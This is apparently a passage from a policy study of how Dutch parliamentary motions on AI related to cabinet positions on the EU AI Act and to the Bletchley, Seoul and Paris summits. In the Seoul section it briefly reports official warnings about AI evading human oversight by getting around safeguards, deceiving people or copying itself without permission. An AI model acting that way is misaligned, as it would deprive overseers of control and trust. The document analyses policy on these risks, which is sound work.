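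In one question, the members asked what risks Aerdts saw in the AI models themselves, which can find software weaknesses for both defenders and attackers. She answered that AI could greatly shorten the time between the discovery of a weakness and its abuse, and that organisations with poor security would fall further behind. She also cited the AI Act, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to identify those risks and look for vulnerabilities in the models, under the supervision of the European AI Office. She treated malicious users as the source of the danger, as the intelligence services had in 2024.

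Six Dijkstra had worried two years earlier that nobody would be able to switch off an advanced AI, but the complaint in June 2026 was that Washington could do so without asking anyone. The episode is some evidence that a government can force a company to withdraw a frontier model quickly, which any enforceable pause would require. It doesn't show whether a government could shut down a system that resists, and cutting off users is much easier than stopping a company from training the next model in private. The episode also showed a political difficulty for campaigners, because the House members who responded to the US restriction mostly asked how Europe could get its own advanced AI.

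### Dassen's summit and AI tax

Dassen had meanwhile asked about AI in a committee debate on innovation in late June. The minister of economic affairs promised him written answers by 30 June, according to *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (2026), an internal note from the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering. On 30 June Dassen also tabled motions on a European summit and on a tax on AI. Both are in the House's file on the supply of raw materials, an unlikely place to look for AI policy.

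The cabinet had said it saw no need for an EU summit on AI. In *Motie van het lid Dassen* (2026), Dassen objected that AI was developing very quickly and affecting the economy, security and jobs. He asked the government to work toward an emergency meeting of European leaders that summer to discuss the consequences and take action.

Two days later Dassen replaced the text with a milder one, the *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (2026). It dropped the words "emergency" and "this summer" and asked the government only to urge António Costa, the president of the European Council, to hold an extra summit exclusively about AI's effects on the economy, security and society. This was easier to carry out because it no longer depended on 27 leaders changing their summer plans. Dassen kept the sentence calling the cabinet's reading of AI inaccurate, so he was still asking the House to contradict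 the government.

A summit could have discussed loss of control under security, which the first version had named among its reasons but not in its request. Dassen did not say what he meant by security, and leaders with one day to talk might have preferred to discuss cyberattacks or dependence on American suppliers.

In the final version of his other motion, also titled *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (2026), he argued that AI would disrupt the labour market if it replaced jobs too quickly, and that the government should soften the impact. He asked the government to investigate how an AI tax could help and whether the revenue could go into a retraining fund. The Statistics Netherlands survey showed that this is a familiar concern for Dutch voters.

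An AI tax might also slow AI down a little, which could interest people who worry about extinction. But a tax on companies that replace workers with AI would mostly affect how fast they adopt existing systems. Developers with large investors could keep training more capable systems, unless the tax were high enough to reduce their expected profits and other countries had it too.

### How the reasons changed

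The table compares the stated reasons in seven motions about AI in general or its risks, from the research motion of 2023 to Dassen's motions of July 2026. It covers only the texts of the motions, not any other reasons members gave in debate, and it counts each motion regardless of what the House or the minister thought of it.

| Motion | Extinction | Loss of control | Sovereignty or access | Jobs |
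|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, March 2023 (986) | No | No | No | No |
| Impact analysis by each ministry, September 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Threat study and international strategy, April 2024 (1151) | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI council, September 2025 (1403) | No | No | No | No |
| European frontier AI, June 2026 (2405) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Extra European summit, July 2026 (424) | No | No | No | Yes |
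| AI tax, July 2026 (425) | No | No | No | Yes |

Seven motions are too few to show a trend, and a different selection could give different totals. The table also partly reflects who wrote the motions. Dassen wrote all three that mention jobs, and the one about loss of control came from a member who left parliament the next year.

The shift towards sovereignty is easier to believe because the evidence goes beyond one motion. Dependence on foreign technology is also the main subject of the D66 questions and one of the three aims of the international strategy. In 2024 Six Dijkstra and colleagues argued for diplomacy because most advanced AI comes from outside Europe. By 2026 Klos and Dassen were citing the same dependence to argue for building more AI in Europe.

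None of the seven motions gives extinction as a reason, though the MPs who submitted them may have toned down their texts to win support, as Meindertsma did with his petition. The intelligence services did bring up the end of humanity, but they did so to rule it out.

The wording of the requests probably mattered more than the reasons given for them. Nearly the whole House voted for Six Dijkstra's motion, which warned of people losing control of AI, but neither of its two requests repeated the warning. If he had asked the cabinet to report how it would prevent or respond to loss of control, the services could still have said the chance was very small, but the cabinet would have found it harder to present a competitiveness strategy as its answer.

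## Dutch positions on advanced AI in the EU and at international summits

Most of the motions called for studies, plans or advice. Binding rules for companies that build advanced AI come from the EU, where the cabinet negotiated on the AI Act from 2021 until the end of 2023. Before meetings of the EU's telecoms ministers, the responsible ministers sent the House the Dutch position, often with the numbers of the motions they were carrying out. These letters allow a fairly strict test of influence, based on whether the motion came before the position, whether the minister cited it, and whether the minister sought the same thing in the EU as the House had requested.

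### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the act on 21 April 2021 and classified AI by use. The proposal would ban a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants. Makers of chatbots and deepfakes would have to disclose the use of AI. The proposal contained no requirements for general-purpose AI, which fits badly into such a scheme because it has many different uses.

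In *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, then foreign minister Kaag (2021) told the House on 31 May that the cabinet welcomed stricter rules for high-risk systems but found the definition of AI so broad that it could cover any algorithmic information system. The cabinet expected costs to exceed the European Commission's estimate of about €10,000 per high-risk system, and doubted that 1 to 25 staff would be enough for a national supervisor. The dangers it discussed included manipulation, surveillance and violations of privacy. It listed "autonomous action" among the features of AI that could threaten fundamental rights, but its concern was citizens' rights, not whether people could still stop the system.

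A year later the position had changed in two ways. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, Adriaansens (2022) told the House on 20 May that the cabinet could accept a broad definition if the list of high-risk uses was precise. The cabinet now also wanted organisations that use high-risk AI to register it in a European database, as developers already had to, and to tell people when such a system had processed their data. Adriaansens cited no motion for either change. The cabinet could evidently change its position without a motion, so a change that follows a motion is not necessarily due to it.

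In the *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* of 23 November, Adriaansens (2022) announced that the Netherlands would agree to the Council's common position on 6 December. She wrote that the text contained most of what the cabinet wanted. At Dutch request, it would require public bodies to register the high-risk AI they used, allow people to complain to a supervisor, and require developers to consider fundamental rights in their risk analysis. Motions had become more prominent by the autumn, and she discussed four, on national supervision, human-rights assessments and discrimination.

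In one of the four requests, Van Baarle of DENK and others had asked for a Dutch bill, as soon as possible, that would oblige the government and companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Adriaansens answered by describing what the Netherlands had done in Brussels, which did not fit the request for a Dutch bill.

The common position also contained the Council's first rules on general-purpose AI. Systems that could serve a high-risk purpose would have to meet requirements that the Commission would work out later. Adriaansens did not discuss these rules in her letter, which came a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The subject came up only in an attached report on a panel of small businesses, where one question was whether the general-purpose systems underneath a high-risk product would also have to comply. The Netherlands agreed to regulate general-purpose AI, apparently without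 much political attention, four months before the House voted for AI safety research.

### General-purpose models become a priority

The European Parliament adopted its own text in June 2023. Spain, which chaired the Council from July, then negotiated for all member states in trilogues with the Parliament and the Commission. In written answers of 2 October (*Brief Schriftelijk Overleg beantwoording verslag Telecomraad 2 juni 2023*), Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2023) said the cabinet's concerns included transparency requirements for large, multi-purpose AI systems. Four days later, in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, Adriaansens (2023) listed general-purpose AI first among four Dutch priorities. The others were exceptions to the bans, citizens' rights and supervision.

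Adriaansens used ChatGPT as an example to explain what the negotiators disagreed about. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system that runs on GPT-4, a large technical model known as a foundation model. The Council wanted to regulate only general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes. The European Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models directly, with requirements on data and on reducing risks.

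Under the Council's version, a provider that in good faith prohibited high-risk use could avoid the requirements. Parliament's version did not cover someone who used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose without modifying it. The cabinet wanted to close the gap in Parliament's version, according to its answers of 20 October in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023).

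The Dutch position combined elements from both sides. The cabinet wanted providers of general-purpose systems to give essential information to every developer who built on them, even for low-risk products. It also wanted the act itself to include one or more requirements for some of the more complex systems, which could be dangerous regardless of how people used them. Adriaansens gave disinformation and harmful computer code as examples of the dangers. The Netherlands had also joined several other member states in calling for European supervision of AI systems with a systemic impact.

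This was much more than the cabinet had told the House in 2022, and it came six months after the motion on AI safety research. Adriaansens cited several motions by number in the letter, but not that one. She wrote that the Council and Parliament had taken up the subject because generative AI had risen so quickly and attracted political attention. The Dutch priorities also did not include "value alignment", which Rajkowski had suggested in January and Adriaansens had promised to take into EU decision-making.

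The letter reported on the talks the House had requested with organisations in motion 1002. A round table with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took place on 23 August, and one with four small developers followed a week later. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose heads had signed the statement on extinction in May, did not take part. The report came slightly after the House's deadline, but negotiators could still use it.

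At the first round table, someone compared an AI model to a hammer, which people can use for many purposes. The companies saw this as a reason to regulate their customers' products rather than their models, arguing that the risk was mainly in the application. Dobbe had used the same comparison to argue for looking at the whole organisation around an AI system. The cabinet did not fully accept the companies' argument, since it wanted requirements for some systems regardless of their use.

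PVV members thought it was much too early for any regulation of these techniques and asked the cabinet to follow a German discussion paper from September. The cabinet declined to say which parts of the paper it agreed with, but said that public unease about the more complex systems was "justified" and that requirements were therefore important. It left open what these should be, with monitoring, compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct, external audits and checks by supervisors all possible.

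### The dispute of November 2023

In November France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models, under which developers would follow codes of conduct and the act would not impose binding requirements on the models. On 21 November Adriaansens and van Huffelen (2023), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en de Staatssecretaris*, told the House that the Council was discussing foundation models a great deal and that the Dutch position was unchanged. This was not very informative, because a month earlier the cabinet had named compulsory self-regulation as an option.

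D66 members wanted a clearer answer. They asked the cabinet to promise that the Netherlands would stand by its earlier position and regard self-regulation through codes of conduct as insufficient. Socialist Party members also asked what the cabinet thought of the dispute. The cabinet replied on 1 December, in another Tweede Kamer *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), that foundation models could carry inherent risks and that the act should impose proportionate obligations on their providers. It wanted:

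- clear definitions that would stay usable as the technology changed
- transparency requirements for all foundation models
- preferably, a duty to analyse and reduce risks, at least for larger and more complex models that could cause "systemic risks", including risks to public safety and human rights
- strong European supervision

The cabinet considered codes of practice insufficient on their own. It was willing to let codes fill in the details of legal requirements, provided that someone could enforce them.

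This was firmer than the answer in October, and on codes it closely followed the wording of D66's question. If parliament influenced the Dutch position on general-purpose models, it therefore probably did so through this written question rather than through a motion. But the three countries' proposal had forced other governments to take sides, so the cabinet may have become firmer without D66. Dutch negotiators may also have been making the same argument in private for weeks.

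Outsiders can hardly check this because the cabinet kept negotiating positions confidential. In October, Adriaansens and Van Huffelen had argued that revealing what other member states said in confidence could harm the interests of the state. PVV members complained that the ministers' reports on Council meetings read like a school newspaper. They asked how many countries "several member states" meant, and whether anyone had listened when the Netherlands "asked for attention" to something. The ministers promised little beyond what they already did.

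Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Under the act, providers of general-purpose models generally have to inform developers who build on those models. The Commission's AI Office enforces the act's rules on systemic risk, which Aerdts cited in 2026. The result is close to what the Netherlands had asked for, but the European Parliament had wanted binding requirements for these models since June. Adriaansens had warned that a single member state had limited direct influence in the trilogues, because the presidency negotiates for all member states and trades concessions on one subject for gains on another.

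The act goes further than the Dutch position in one respect. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. The ministers' letters and answers on the act from October to December 2023 do not mention either of these, or extinction.

### Which positions followed a motion

The table applies the test to the main positions. The order is based on when each position first appeared in the 2021 assessment or the letters and answers of 2022 and 2023. The Netherlands may have held a position before publishing it.

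| Dutch position | Motion | Which came first | Cited by the minister | Same as the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision at national level | Leijten and Rajkowski (935) | Position | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people that high-risk AI played a part in a decision about them | Leijten (987) | Position | Yes | Mostly; the motion also wanted people to know which data were used |
| Checking AI for risks to human rights | Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (835) | Motion | Yes | Partly |
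| Stricter rules for recommendation algorithms | Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (193) | Motion | Yes | Weaker; the motion wanted a ban |
| Watermarks on AI material that draws on copyrighted sources | Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (185) | Motion | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements for general-purpose AI | AI safety research (986) | First rules before the motion, stricter position after it | No | No; the motion asked for research |

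When the cabinet cites a motion, that alone is weak evidence that the motion changed its position. When Socialist Party members asked about Leijten's motion, the cabinet answered that it had already pressed for a duty to inform people before the House adopted the motion. The letter of May 2022 confirms this. The motion may have made the cabinet persist, since the Netherlands kept asking for the duty in the trilogues after failing to get it into the Council's common position. The final act contains such a duty and a right to an explanation, but the European Parliament had proposed both.

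The motion on human-rights assessments influenced the cabinet's letters more than its demands. Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted to make an assessment compulsory before anyone used an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The Netherlands got the Council to strengthen the risk analysis by developers, which Adriaansens described as in line with the motion. The European Parliament then proposed an extensive assessment by users of high-risk AI, which was closer to what the motion requested. The cabinet criticised this proposal because it feared duplicate work and unclear obligations, and proposed that users should assess only risks the developer could not have identified.

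The motions on recommendation algorithms and watermarks, both by Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, are the best evidence that the House had influence. Neither subject appears as a Dutch demand in the earlier letters, and the cabinet raised both with the Spanish presidency and cited the motions. On recommendation algorithms, the cabinet did less than the House wanted. It supported the European Parliament's proposal to classify those of the largest platforms as high-risk, which would have allowed them under conditions. Negotiators left them off the final list of high-risk uses. The final act does require providers to mark AI-generated material in a way that computers can detect, whether or not the material draws on copyrighted work.

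Both motions specified what the cabinet should raise and in which negotiation. The motion on AI safety research covered only research, so a minister preparing for a trilogue had no reason to cite it. The missing citation is good evidence that the motion did not shape the Dutch position on general-purpose AI, but not that the cabinet ignored the House.

### Other reasons for the Dutch position

The childcare benefits scandal explains the early Dutch priorities better than any single motion. A parliamentary inquiry reported on it in December 2020, and Rutte's third cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Parents had not known why the tax authority had selected them for checks. The Netherlands later asked for a public register, a duty to inform people and a right to complain. In November 2022 Adriaansens noted that the list of high-risk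 uses included AI that determines whether people are entitled to *toeslagen*, benefits such as the childcare allowance. She did not name the scandal in her passage on the act, but she probably had it in mind when she chose the example.

The scandal also gave members of parliament a reason to table motions on discrimination and transparency. Motions and cabinet positions may therefore resemble each other because both were responses to the same failure. This seriously weakens any claim that one caused the other, even with the citations in the ministers' letters.

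The scandal led the cabinet to demand safeguards, but it was much less willing to support bans. In October 2023 it objected that some of Parliament's proposed bans would cause problems for public bodies, including tax and social security authorities. D66 members supported Parliament's proposed ban on predictive algorithms in areas such as policing. The cabinet recognised the risks to human rights but thought such systems could be fair with enough safeguards, and wanted to put all of them on the high-risk list.

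The Dutch cabinet also took a compromise position on live facial recognition and similar techniques in public spaces. It supported a ban for law enforcement with exceptions, while Dutch digital-rights groups wanted a complete ban. The cabinet considered three of the Council's exceptions too broad. One allowed these techniques in investigations of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law. The cabinet wanted to delete this exception because a member state might one day criminalise a sexual orientation.

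The scandal explains little about the Dutch position on general-purpose models, since the tax authority had used a risk model built for one purpose. Economic interests may explain more. Rules on foundation models would have directly affected two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The Netherlands had no comparable developer, but it had many companies that could build products on other companies' models. According to the Tweede Kamer report, the cabinet argued in its answers of 20 October that more transparency would not slow innovation by model makers and would make innovation easier for developers further down the chain. The ministers did not present this as a Dutch advantage, so the economic motive is an inference, but it fits the division between the countries well.

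The wish for technological independence is a weaker explanation. The cabinet had this wish from the start, and Kaag welcomed European leadership in AI in her assessment partly because it could strengthen the EU's strategic autonomy. But in 2023 the same wish could just as easily have led the Netherlands to side with France and Germany and spare Europe's few model developers. The cabinet dealt with digital autonomy mostly in a separate policy agenda, sent to the House on 17 October 2023. Independence became a leading argument about advanced AI only later, and mainly in favour of building it.

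Of the reasons the cabinet gave for requirements on complex general-purpose systems, the Observatory could have influenced only public unease. By October 2023, Barten had spent two years trying to create concern about advanced AI. But the cabinet did not specify what people were uneasy about. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the June petition had all attracted attention, and the examples Adriaansens had given two weeks earlier were disinformation and harmful code. The Observatory may have contributed a little to this unease, but the requirements addressed more ordinary dangers.

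### After the agreement on the AI Act

The act left the details of the rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act. The Netherlands had said in December 2023 that it could accept a code that fills in legal requirements but does not replace them, as this one does. The code goes beyond the Dutch letters of 2023 by requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to assess loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

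In May 2024 the cabinet sent the House an assessment of the tasks of the new supervisor, the AI Office, as it had promised in an earlier fiche (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The assessment concerned the "strong European supervision" that the cabinet had asked for during the dispute with France, Germany and Italy.

EU ministers discussed better regulation in general in November 2024. By the end of that year, the Netherlands had also proposed a similar debate on the quality of digital legislation at a future telecoms meeting, according to the Directie Europese en Internationale Zaken, the European affairs department at the Ministry of Economic Affairs. A year later, the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act and delay its requirements for high-risk systems.

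The Dutch proposal fits the cabinet's concern about costs and paperwork, which goes back to 2021. It does not show that the Netherlands wanted a delay, because better regulation can also mean clearer rules or better enforcement. Delaying the high-risk requirements would mostly affect the protection against discrimination that Dutch members of parliament had repeatedly asked for in motions. The requirements for general-purpose models, which matter more for loss of control, had applied since August 2025.

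In 2026 European governments were also discussing whether to develop frontier AI together. Two months after the motion by Klos and Dassen, Aerdts reported Dutch interest in the French-German project. But Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June had given the cabinet and the motion's sponsors the same reason to act, so the timing alone does not show that the motion had any effect.

### The summits from Bletchley to Paris

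The Netherlands accepted language about losing control of AI in a summit declaration before it used such language in its letters on the AI Act. Van Huffelen attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the Netherlands, and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. The declaration mentioned unintended problems of control among the possible causes. A month later, the cabinet explained to the House what it meant by systemic risks from foundation models, and named public safety and human rights. Public safety may well include loss of control, but the cabinet did not say so.

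No Dutch motion had asked for the Bletchley wording. Six Dijkstra tabled his motion five months later and referred to the summit in his speech, so the summit may have influenced the motion.

On 14 May 2024 the House adopted Six Dijkstra's motion on advanced systems that people might lose control of. Eight days later, at the next summit, in Seoul, the Netherlands, 26 other countries and the EU issued a ministerial statement that warned of AI evading human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The motion probably didn't prompt the statement, although the subject is almost the same, because so many governments could hardly have negotiated a text in response to a Dutch vote the week before. A Dutch proposal or amendment to the text, made after the vote and on the House's instructions, would be better evidence that the motion had an influence.

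The Netherlands had a smaller part in joint research on AI safety. Ten countries and the EU signed a separate statement in Seoul on cooperation in the science of AI safety, but the Netherlands was not one of the ten. The international network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the statement also started without a separate Dutch member, although the European AI Office takes part for the EU. The Observatory's treaty relies on such institutes, so under it the Netherlands would depend on an EU body whose decisions it could only partly influence.

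At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved to access, sustainability and economic benefits. The Netherlands signed the final statement, which did not repeat the warnings about control from Bletchley and Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The Netherlands had now supported three texts with very different priorities, each time alongside most of its European partners. Its signatures are therefore better evidence that it wanted to stay with those partners than that it had a distinct policy on loss of control.
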